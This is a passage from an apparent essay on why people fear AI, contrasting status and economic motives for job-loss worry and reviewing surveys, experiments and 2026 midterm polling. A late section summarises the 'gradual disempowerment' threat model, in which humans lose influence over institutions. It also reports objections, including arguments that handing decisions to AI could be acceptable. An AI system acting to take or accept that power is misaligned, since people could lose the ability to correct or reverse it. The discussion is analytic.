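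This doesn't make status special, because people generally dislike losing something, including money, more than they like gaining the same thing. The third experiment is more informative because it made people divide resources between status and other goods. People who risked losing status put more resources into protecting it than people who could gain status put into gaining it, and left less for the group and for possible earnings. A senior lawyer with the same priorities might oppose software that would increase her firm's profits and her own bonus, because it would make her judgment less impressive to clients.

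Participants in these experiments weren't asked to weigh their status against a small chance of disaster, so the results can't show that anyone would put status first.

### The argument over the 2016 election

Political scientists faced a similar problem in explaining why Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016. In *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), Diana Mutz rejected a popular explanation that people who had lost jobs or income were punishing the party in power.

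Mutz used a survey of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016 to check what had changed for people who moved towards Trump. People whose finances had got worse did not shift the most, which counts against hardship as the explanation. The Republican candidate gained support among people who found Trump closer to their own views on trade and China than Mitt Romney had been in 2012. Mutz took this as a sign of status threat. In her account, white Americans, Christians and men feared for their dominant position at home, and many Americans feared for their country's position in the world.

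The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018). His main objection was that opinions about trade and immigration can reflect economic interests as well as concern for status. A steelworker may oppose Chinese imports because he fears for his wages or because he resents seeing another country overtake his own, and his survey answer would be the same either way. Morgan concluded that the data could not establish which motive mattered more, and that the changes between 2012 and 2016 were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status.

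In her *Response to Morgan* (2018), Mutz argued that people's views on trade have little to do with their own finances, so Morgan had no good reason to count those views as material interest. Her point about personal finances is fair, but a person can oppose trade because it seems bad for the country's economy, which is neither self-interest nor a concern about status.

Morgan's objection also applies to claims about AI, since fear of losing a job can be about money or status. Mutz had data on how her respondents' finances had changed, but most polls on AI don't include this information. Worry among people with secure incomes doesn't rule out the economic explanation either, since they may be thinking of the country's jobs rather than their own.

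Even if Mutz is right, her result does not easily apply to AI, because the groups in her account are defined by race, religion, sex and nationality, while AI threatens the standing of occupations. A translator who loses clients to software does not lose status as a Christian or an American. Her use of repeated surveys is the part of her method most worth copying. Researchers could follow the same workers for several years as AI enters their trade, and record their income, how respected they feel, and how much they worry about both job loss and AI catastrophe.

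### Robots and the radical right

Research on older kinds of automation deals more directly with the standing of occupations. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The politics of social status*, used surveys from 20 rich democracies in which people rated their own standing in society. Those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, men without a college education had also fallen in status relative to others since 1987. Gidron and Hall think economic and cultural changes both lower people's sense of standing, which leads some of them to the populist right. They therefore treat status as compatible with economic explanations.

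Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed individual workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. He focused on lower-middle-class people in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, because computers and robots have reduced these jobs the most. Support for right-wing populists came from workers who kept such jobs but saw themselves slipping relative to others, not from those who had become poor. This is good evidence that a fall in relative position can matter politically without a fall in income. But a clerk whose office employs fewer people each year also has a financial reason to worry, even if her salary has never been cut.

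Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply look at people's current jobs. A former welder who now drives a taxi would seem safe from robots, although a robot may be the reason he drives a taxi. They therefore estimated which jobs a person with his background would probably have held before robots arrived:

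exposure = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) × R

Here p is the probability that a person would have had each job in the old labour market, a is how easily machines can do that job, and R is how fast the country was adopting robots. If a man would have had a 60% chance of being a welder and a 40% chance of being a driver, and a is 0.9 for welders and 0.3 for drivers, the sum in brackets is 0.66.

People more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. The link remained when the researchers accounted for status threat, traditional values and hostility to immigrants. This counts against the view that automation affects politics mainly through status, unless the survey measured status threat badly. But the researchers also found that exposure to robots and these other motives affected each other, so status may still play a role.

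Both studies relate status or robots to votes, but neither asks people how they expect their status to change. Manschein (2023), in *AI and the Future of Politics*, describes a Finnish study that did ask and found that people who expected their status to fall were more inclined to support the populist right. Manschein also describes an American experiment in which people who read about a company dismissing workers because of new technology responded by wanting fewer immigrants and higher tariffs. If people blame foreigners for job losses caused by machines, some of AI's political effect will not appear in polls about AI.

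Comparing countries is another way to separate status from money. In *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, Shoss and Ciarlante (2022) found in a 2017 European survey that people in countries with more unequal incomes were more likely to see robots and AI as a threat to jobs in general. This held even after they controlled for how threatened people felt in their own job. They argue that inequality makes people more anxious about their place in the hierarchy and more alert to anything that could disrupt it.

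Shoss and Ciarlante's reasoning also leaves room for an explanation based on money. People of low status in an unequal country are poorer as well as less respected, and Shoss and Ciarlante mention both the economic and the psychological harm of losing status. But an earlier study they cite found mostly no consistent effect of safety nets on fear of robots, which counts somewhat against the money explanation. Only about 10% of the variation in that study was between countries, and national averages can't explain the rest, which was between people in the same country. Most people in most of 38 European countries think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, according to LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, which links this belief to people's views of democracy.

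### Warning people about their jobs

Unlike surveys of voters, experiments can isolate the effect of learning about a threat, because researchers decide at random who learns about it. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the risk of automation, in general or for their own job, and then asked which policies they wanted. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that people changed their beliefs about automation but not their views on policy. It also describes a Spanish experiment that found more support for slowing technology down, but not for compensating workers. Slowing a technology protects a worker's position as well as her pay, while compensation protects only her pay. The Spanish result therefore gives some support to the status explanation, though people may just trust a job more than government payments.

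Golin and Rauh (2023) got a different result from about 4,300 American workers in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years at 35%. Golin and Rauh then told some of them the average estimate from an earlier survey of people in their occupation, which was higher than some workers' own guesses and lower than others'.

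Workers who learned that the risk of automation was higher than they had thought wanted higher taxes and a larger universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The most optimistic, whose guesses were at least 50 percentage points below the figure they were given, wanted a tax rate four points higher and a basic income about twice as large. They were also more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

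Golin and Rauh may have found an effect where Zhang did not because they compared the information with each worker's own guess. Without that comparison, good news for some workers can cancel out bad news for others. A basic income replaces lost wages but not lost prestige, so support for it looks like the reaction of people who are worried about money. Bad news also moved workers to the left, while Manschein notes that scholars who emphasise status expect a move towards the populist right. Joining a union is harder to interpret, since a union can protect both the wage and the position.

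Haslberger and colleagues let people try AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those encouraged to use it were no more likely than the rest to think that technology, or a person who was better with technology, would take their job. They became more positive about AI and more supportive of social spending. The researchers suggest that people expected to benefit themselves but worried about others.

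The people who used ChatGPT were also less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. Their fear for their jobs had not changed, so job loss ranked slightly higher relative to catastrophe, although nothing suggests that they felt a greater threat to their status. Using a chatbot to tidy up an email may make AI seem too ordinary to threaten humanity. This is a simpler explanation than status for part of the public's ranking, and it would apply to anyone who uses AI for everyday chores.

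Only Manschein's experiment, a master's thesis with 752 participants, tested the status explanation directly. Some participants chatted freely with an AI model, while others watched a video about the technology or did neither. Agreement that the general will of the people should prevail was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher among those who chatted with the AI, but their support for redistribution did not change. Manschein had expected anxiety about future status to explain the rise in populist attitudes, but the analysis pointed to economic interest instead. That analysis relies on strong assumptions, and a single statement is a limited measure of populism.

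Both experiments date from 2023, when few people had used generative AI at work. Office workers who see colleagues hand whole projects to AI agents might react very differently today. Gallup's figures on obsolete jobs have risen since then, which suggests that at least some do.

### A robot or a colleague

A simple status explanation is that people fear AI because being replaced by a machine is humiliating. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni tested a very similar idea before generative AI existed. They ran 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

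In the first of these, people imagined a company that was going to replace its staff with either new employees or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of those who imagined watching from outside preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job. The same reversal appeared in questions about anger, sadness and frustration, and among people who had recently become unemployed. Big Think describes a similar preference among 296 manufacturing workers, a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon.

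*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) attributes the reversal to how people compare themselves with others. Workers replaced by a human can infer that somebody else is better at the job, whereas losing the job to a robot implies much less about them, since few people are ashamed of being slower than a calculator. People therefore saw a robot as less of a threat to their self-worth but more of a threat to their economic future, presumably because a skill that a machine can replace is hard to sell to any employer. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* adds that the threat to self-worth matters more to people when the job is their own, which is why workers and observers disagree.

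This is nearly the opposite of what the simple status explanation predicts. If wounded pride were the main reason to fear losing work, people should fear AI less than an ambitious new colleague. In these studies, a robot is worse than a person because it raises the prospect of long-term unemployment, which is mainly a financial worry. The researchers therefore suggested that people who lose their job to a robot need new skills more than help with their self-esteem.

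A more careful version of the status explanation is still plausible. The studies compared two ways of losing a job, so they show only that being replaced by a robot hurts pride less than being replaced by a person. Being replaced by a robot may still do harm. Self-worth also differs from standing in the eyes of others. A dismissed bookkeeper may not feel inferior to the software, but she still has to tell her neighbours that she is out of work, and they may not care who or what replaced her. And when AI replaces workers in some occupations but not others, those workers fall behind everyone who still has a job.

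People may also compare themselves with machines more than they did in 2019. Manschein suggests that earlier technology was too inconspicuous to invite comparison and that AI may have changed this. An industrial robot can weld faster than a person, but it can't write. AI now writes, argues and proves theorems, so a novelist or a mathematician may feel outclassed in a way that a welder did not. A cheap repeat of the first of Granulo's studies, using today's AI, would show whether the reversal still holds.

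### When AI helps the person below

People often lose standing at work without being replaced. Manschein cites early studies in which generative AI helped less skilled workers the most and narrowed the gap between them and their more skilled colleagues. An experienced copywriter, for example, might have a junior colleague who can now write nearly as well as she does by using AI. She keeps her job and salary, but fewer people ask her for advice. This is Case A, and it also resembles the game in which players had to give away $2, because outside help raises the person just below her and she loses only rank.

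In that game, most people accepted the loss of rank, and those who were reluctant were mostly near the bottom. If workplaces are similar, only a minority would resent AI for helping others catch up. Resentment could be stronger than in the game, though, because the copywriter earned her lead over many years, while a computer gave the players theirs a minute earlier. Granulo and colleagues, however, found that people felt less threatened by a human replacement who relied on technology such as AI than by one who did not, perhaps because they gave the technology some of the credit.

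Case B needs a different comparison. The workers in Golin and Rauh's study, who asked for a larger basic income when they heard bad news, would probably strongly mind a fall in everyone's income. A person who chose the $50,000 world in Solnick and Hemenway's survey might mind it much less. Both kinds of people seem to exist, but researchers have not yet asked the same workers about both cases, or checked whether those who mind Case A more also put job loss above catastrophe.

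## Irrelevance and the fear of no longer being needed

If AI outdid every worker at once, a senior copywriter, her junior colleague and their boss would all become unnecessary, but none would lose rank to the others. Fear for status alone can't easily explain why some people find total replacement the most frightening prospect. An electrician who answered an April 2026 poll, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, thought his job was safe for 10 to 20 years. But he was terrified that in 50 years there might be no job left that needed a human, and that "even I won't be essential".

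### What people could still lose

A person could lose standing relative to machines or to the people who own them. Studies by Granulo and colleagues suggest that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less than losing to a person, so the comparison with owners may matter more. If a few thousand people owned all the AI systems, everyone else could keep the same rank relative to one another while falling far behind the owners.

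Workers could also lose bargaining power, the ability to get something by threatening to withhold their work. Suppose a translator's work is worth $60,000 a year to a firm and nobody else can do it. The firm would lose that much if she left, so it has a good reason to keep her happy. Once software can do the same work for $1,000 a year, her leaving would cost the firm at most $1,000. A general strike today would stop nearly everything, but it would stop almost nothing in Case C, where everyone lives comfortably and nobody needs anyone's work.

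People can have plenty to do and still become irrelevant. Having a purpose is easy to confuse with being needed, but a man who restores old clocks that nobody will ever see has a purpose even though nobody needs him to do it. A night guard at a warehouse may be badly needed and find the job pointless.

| What people could lose | Case B: all incomes fall equally | Case C: comfort, but no needed work |
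|---|---|---|
| Money | Falls | Secure |
| Standing among other people | Same | No general fall |
| Standing compared with machines and their owners | Same | Falls |
| Bargaining power | Same | Mostly gone |
| Purpose | Same | Depends on the person |
| Being of use through work | Same | Gone |

Someone who dreads Case C despite the guaranteed comfort must be worried about something in the table other than money. Case C is only about work, though, so a small child, for example, would still need her grandmother.

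### What work provides besides pay

*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, is the best-known study of what people lose when they lose their jobs. It describes an Austrian village where nearly everyone became unemployed when the only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. The researchers called the villagers' sudden abundance of free time a "tragic gift", because people who had always lived by the factory's hours could not organise their days without them.

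In Jahoda's later model, the five unintended benefits of work are a structured day, contact with people outside the family, status, activity and a share in a collective purpose. Collective purpose includes the sense of being useful to other people, so losing it comes closest to becoming irrelevant.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies to test this model. The first column of figures below shows how much more of each benefit employed people reported than unemployed people, in standard deviations. The gap of 0.94 for status means the average employed person reported more status than about 83% of unemployed people. The second column shows how strongly each benefit predicted mental health with the other five held constant.

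| Benefit of work | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each loss contributes to the harm of unemployment. Money accounts for about 31% of the total, status for 26%, time structure for 19% and purpose for 16%. On this estimate, losing status does more harm than no longer being useful, but less than losing money.

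The calculation treats correlations as causes, and some of the influence probably runs the other way. Depression may make a person feel useless and may also cause her to lose her job. The six benefits together explained only 19% of the differences in mental health. Most of the studies came from Australia, North America and western Europe. Paul and colleagues also found some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

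### Why retirement cheers up the unemployed

People who lose a job lose all of these benefits together, so it's hard to tell which loss hurts. Hetschko and colleagues' study of unemployed people who retired helps to isolate one of them. Retirement gives these people no colleagues or timetable and hardly changes their income. The main difference is that others no longer expect them to work.

The study used a yearly survey of the same people from 1984 to 2009, including 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 just before retirement to 6.47 just after, while the average for people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. According to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the published version puts the rise at around 0.3 points, about twice what newlyweds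 gain.

Retirement helped these people even though it gave them no structure, company or activity, so the three economists blame their earlier unhappiness on the norm of having a job rather than on the lack of those things. An earlier study they cite fits this explanation. It found that long-term unemployed people had about as many good and bad feelings over a day as employed people did, but were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole, as we would expect if they were judging their lives by a standard they could not meet.

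The rise could have other causes. A pension is safer than an unemployment benefit, which the state may withdraw from someone who refuses a job. Retirement also ends the misery of applying for work. People who had been looking for a job gained about 0.4 points more than those who had not, though this difference could be due to chance. Men gained clearly, but women did so only if they had also been unemployed earlier in life. The economists argue that the difference between men and women supports their view, because the expectation to work falls more heavily on men.

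Hetschko and colleagues have stated their conclusion with varying confidence. In the 2011 working paper, they call the norm "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of wellbeing. In an article for VoxEU, they attribute "the major portion" of the long-term psychological harm to lost identity. Their most cautious claim, which is also the best supported, appears in a short summary, where they say that identity explains the loss "at least to some extent".

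### If nobody is expected to work

If the economists are right, an AI that replaced everyone might hurt each person replaced less than one that replaced a tenth of people, because the norm that people should work would be unlikely to survive if nobody could. Ordinary recessions provide some evidence for this. Hetschko and colleagues describe British research from 2003 that found a smaller gap in wellbeing between unemployed and employed people in regions with higher unemployment. Researchers have since found much the same in Australia, South Africa and Germany.

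But the gap can also close because people who still have jobs start to fear losing them. And most people work even in a depressed region, so these studies involve a weaker norm, not the absence of one.

Marienthal came closer to that. Most families there lost their work at the same time, so unemployed villagers were in the same position as their neighbours. If only the norm mattered, this should have protected them, and it evidently did not. But they were also desperately poor, and people in the rest of Austria still expected them to work, so the village is not a clean test either.

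Evidence on retired people is better reason to think that usefulness matters apart from norms. Paul and colleagues found that retired people reported much more status than the unemployed (a gap of 0.72) but only slightly more collective purpose (0.25). They reported almost as much status as people in work, but much less collective purpose. In *The need for work*, Paul and Batinic (2009) found a similar pattern among 998 Germans. Employees reported more collective purpose than students, homemakers and retired people did, but not significantly more status. Even unskilled manual workers had more access to the non-financial benefits of work, such as purpose and a structured day, than people without jobs.

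So society can excuse people from working, which restores most of their status but doesn't make them feel useful. In Case C, people might be spared the shame of unemployment but still feel that nobody needs them.

How much they would mind is less clear. Retired people report less purpose than workers, yet in the German panel people who retired from a job were as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. Perhaps the free time made up for what they lost. They had also spent decades being needed, and most could still help a neighbour with something the neighbour couldn't do. A 20-year-old in Case C would have no career to look back on, and neighbours would go to an AI for help instead.

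### What surveys have asked about meaning

No pollster seems to have recently asked people directly whether they fear that AI will leave them unneeded. The nearest question comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University, which had the polling firm SSRS ask 1,005 American adults in July 2025 what effect AI would have by 2035 on "self-identity, meaning and purpose in life". Of these, 42% expected more harm than good, and 9% expected more good than harm.

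People expected AI to do more harm than good to all 12 human capacities in the poll, so purpose did not stand out. For people's sense of individual agency, 49% expected more harm and 11% more good, and for confidence in their own abilities, the figures were 43% and 17%. These answers may have more to do with relying on AI than with becoming unnecessary, like the fear of cognitive dependency in Anthropic's survey. People were less gloomy about "the essence of being human" as a whole, with 41% expecting a fairly equal mix of good and bad changes, 25% mostly bad ones and 9% mostly good ones.

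The question about purpose was also about people in general, and the survey introduced the subject as humans' interactions with AI. A respondent could have answered without thinking of work, for example by picturing a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all night.

Change Research asked more directly about work, with a question on what people should do "to earn a living and feel like they have a purpose" if AI keeps doing more of it. Nearly 1,000 of the 2,702 registered voters it surveyed answered in their own words. The most common answers involved work that requires human presence and care, such as nursing and therapy. Many others recommended skilled trades, and one man said a trade makes a person "more indispensable". Both answers amount to finding work that other people will still need a human to do. But the question combined income with purpose, so the answers can't show which mattered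 more. Those who called for a universal basic income, most of them Democrats, evidently thought people could find a purpose without a wage.

Work may also give people less purpose than participants in this debate assume. In August 2025, Gallup and the charitable organisation Stand Together surveyed 4,475 American workers, with questions that included whether their work benefited others. Fewer than a fifth had a strong sense of purpose at work, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Fewer than 1 in 5 Americans feel their job has purpose*. The rest might still miss their jobs for other reasons, or realise how much being needed mattered to them only after losing their jobs.

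Other surveys have found more positive views of AI. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had influenced their lives positively overall, and only about 4% said its influence had been negative. They were describing their lives so far, when most of them were presumably still needed at work. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on a year of surveys in many countries, reports that 53% expected AI to improve their community's wellbeing and 23% expected it to make things worse. It concludes that people see AI as a threat to jobs but not necessarily to the social fabric. If so, fear of irrelevance is probably not widespread, although people can expect their community to do well and still worry that it won't need them.

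There is even less evidence on dignity. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, write that arguments about human dignity have merit but seem to have "limited political salience", though this is their impression of the debate rather than a poll result. No one seems to have run an experiment by promising people a full income, telling half of them that AI will make their work unnecessary, and measuring what they then fear. Without one, nobody can say how much of the worry about jobs is worry about no longer being needed.

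### When institutions no longer need people

Being needed also protects people. A government whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason to keep its citizens reasonably content, and a company that can't run without its staff has to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection and so lead to a catastrophe, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

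1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI will take over much of this work, since companies and states that refuse to use it will fall behind those that do.
4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases will also count for less.
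5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. People who earn less have less say in politics, for example, and a weaker say in politics makes it harder to win back the income.
6. Eventually people can no longer recover their influence, and perhaps cannot even secure what they need to survive.

The argument depends mostly on the step from needing people less to serving them less. Supporters often point to rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It argues that governments living on AI revenue would similarly lose their incentive to look after citizens, and that they should pass the tax before this happens.

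The paper goes too far when it claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the state has shared a good deal of its oil income. Citizens there lack a say in how the country is run. These states suggest that people can lose influence and still live comfortably, which is close to Case C. Norway is a harder case for the argument, since it has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' labour.

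Case C assumed that everyone's comfort was secure. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, it would not stay secure for long, because the people who depended on it could not defend it. Even if the comfort lasted, the loss of influence could itself be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. For this to happen, people must have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Relying on AI is not enough, since people delegate decisions all the time and keep the power to change the rules.

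### Objections to the argument

The most detailed criticism is researcher Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which points out that people can have economic power without earning wages. Some would still own shares, land and the AI systems, and could have AI invest the profits. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it and give the revenue to people.

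But property and welfare payments depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more by working, but in Case C she could not. People can also keep formal ownership of something after they lose control of it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. However, it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution for English kings to lose their power, so their history supports the idea of an open struggle at least as well as that of a slow drift.

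Davidson expects a small number of people to end up with power, and he doubts that everyone would lose it. The heads of governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if researchers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

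Whether a few people keep all the power might make little difference to most people, since a former bookkeeper would have no influence either way. But it matters for explaining her fear, because if a few people do keep all the power, everyone else really has fallen below them, and status becomes relevant again.

Davidson also thinks that people could deal with the problem as it appears, because it would develop slowly and in plain sight. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. In Kulveit and his co-authors' scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička considers this implausible, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

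If so, fear of irrelevance could help prevent it by leading people to demand guarantees while employers and governments still need them. Waiting for clear evidence is risky because a strike works only while the strikers are hard to replace. By the time the danger is obvious, workers may have lost their best means of resisting.

Another objection is that losing power need not be bad. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit online, compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution, a change most people today do not regret. Davidson similarly argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are wiser and less selfish than people. However, the aristocrats lost power to other human beings and kept the same legal protections as everyone else. People who handed power to AI would need to be sure that it would keep protecting them,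 because they might not be able to reverse the decision.

These objections don't rule out the argument, but together they make it look less likely that all humans will lose power completely than that a few will run the world. In either case, job loss would be a step towards catastrophe rather than a competing worry. One woman under 35 who answered Change Research's question seems to have feared something like this. She wrote that there would be nothing to do and that everyone except billionaires would starve to death. Given a list like Anthropic's, she might well have marked job loss and not rogue AI, and she would then have been counted among the people who worry about work but not about catastrophe.

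## How worry about AI becomes a political priority, or fails to

Politicians have little reason to act on even a common fear unless it might win or lose them votes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% of respondents thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely and did not list AI.

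Therefore, only about 2% both expected extinction and listed AI. On these figures, roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The comparison is imprecise because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to how high people ranked it.

Voters can care about AI without naming it as one of their top two issues. A voter who names her rent and her mother's hospital treatment cannot also name AI, however much it frightens her. Some of those who called extinction likely may also have been thinking of the distant future.

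### Why politicians can ignore what most people want

A simple model of voting shows why issue salience, the importance of a matter relative to all others, can count for more than agreement. A voter gives each candidate a score and picks the higher one:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here a is how much the candidate agrees with her on an issue, from 0 to 10, and w is the weight she gives that issue. The weights add up to 1.

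Suppose a nurse gives prices a weight of 0.6, health care 0.35 and AI 0.05 when she votes. She scores one candidate 7 on prices, 6 on health care and 0 on AI, because he opposes every kind of AI regulation. She scores his rival 5, 5 and 10. The weighted totals are 6.3 and 5.25, so she votes for the first candidate even though she completely disagrees with him about AI. If her weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals would be 4.6 and 6.5, and she would vote for the rival without having changed her opinion of AI.

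An issue also can't decide a vote if the candidates agree about it, however much voters care. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91% of Americans in Quinnipiac University's September poll considered guardrails on AI important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Any candidate can promise guardrails, and few would promise to remove them. Neither party had majority support on AI policy either. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on it.

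Senior congressional staff seem to have known how little AI mattered to voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living was named by 93%, while 6% named AI or data centres (the warehouses of computers that AI runs on).

### Half a per cent or half the voters

By November, estimates of how many voters cared about AI ranged from almost nobody to a majority, mostly because the questions differed.

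In a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres were the most important issue in deciding their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). The figures were slightly higher in polls that asked respondents to choose from a list. In one, 1% chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% chose it as the second biggest (Echelon Insights, *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). In an October NBC News poll, 3% chose AI data centres as the most important issue (cited in Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026).

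The figures are much higher when people can call several issues important. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, described by EconoTimes, 35% put AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Respondents chose more than three of these five issues on average, but most left AI out even though they could have included it without leaving out another issue.

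*With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), which reports Pew's midterm survey, found much the same order among the older issues. Of 3,917 registered voters, 84% said the economy was very important to their vote, followed by the future of democracy at 73% and health care at 68%. The AP Voter Poll, taken around election day, asked voters for their single most important issue. About four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*, 2026), so at most about three in ten named any other issue, including AI.

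The highest figure comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*.

| Question | Share choosing AI or data centres | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue for your vote, in your own words (October) | Under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Most important issue facing the country (October) | 3% | Reason |
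| Two biggest issues facing the country (June) | 4% | Echelon Insights |
| Your two top issues (May and June) | 6% | Jain |
| Among the most important issues for your vote (October) | 35% | EconoTimes |
| A crucial or major factor in your vote (November) | 56% | Gage |

One voter's answers could be consistent with every row. She might rank prices first and health care second, and still say yes when an exit pollster asks whether data centres were a major factor in her vote. The exit poll measures how many people gave the issue some weight, while the *Times* poll measures how many ranked it first. Politicians who fear losing a close race may care about the exit poll figure, but the *Times* figure is a better guide to whether AI could outweigh a voter's other reasons for choosing a party.

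It is also unclear what the 56% had in mind. Gage describes the question as covering AI and data centres, but Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as covering only AI data centres. Someone who votes against a noisy data centre near her home may have no opinion about job loss or extinction.

### Fears that vote under another name

A poll respondent who fears losing her job to AI can choose "jobs and the economy" instead of "artificial intelligence". In Echelon Insights' June poll, 23% chose jobs and the economy as their first or second choice. Someone who fears extinction has no comparable option. He could choose AI, or perhaps national security, but nobody reading the results would know that he meant extinction.

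How a worry about AI is categorized affects politics as well as polling. Governments publish unemployment figures every month, ministers have budgets for jobs, and opposition parties attack the government when the figures are bad. The political system therefore already has ways to respond to fears about work. There is no monthly figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and ministers don't lose their posts when that risk rises.

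Still, most of the 85% who called the economy important were probably not thinking of AI. Echelon Insights listed the cost of living separately from jobs, and twice as many people chose it (46%). Kiley and colleagues connect pessimism about the economy to rising prices, particularly for gas and energy. A pollster could ask everyone who names the economy whether AI is part of the reason, but nobody seems to have done so.

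Loss of standing fits into lists of political issues even less easily than extinction does. A senior lawyer whose juniors no longer need her advice may be earning more than ever, so "the economy" would be an odd choice for her. If the research on status and populist voting applies to her, she might express her resentment through immigration or corruption instead. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, recalls that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". That feeling could fit several of these fears.

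### What AI decided in the midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Polls support this. Mills reports that in a post-election survey by the Republican firm Cygnal, 1% said AI had driven their vote, the least common answer. Donald Trump mattered far more. Kiley and colleagues found that 44% of voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against him, and 19% as a vote for him.

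Local ballots on data centres had a very different result. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures, and opponents of development won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

Both results make sense because voters in a race for Congress have to accept or reject a candidate's positions on AI, prices, abortion and the war together, while a ballot measure covers only one issue. An opinion that would never change anyone's choice of party can therefore still decide a ballot measure. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre in their area, but that they still predominantly voted for Republicans.

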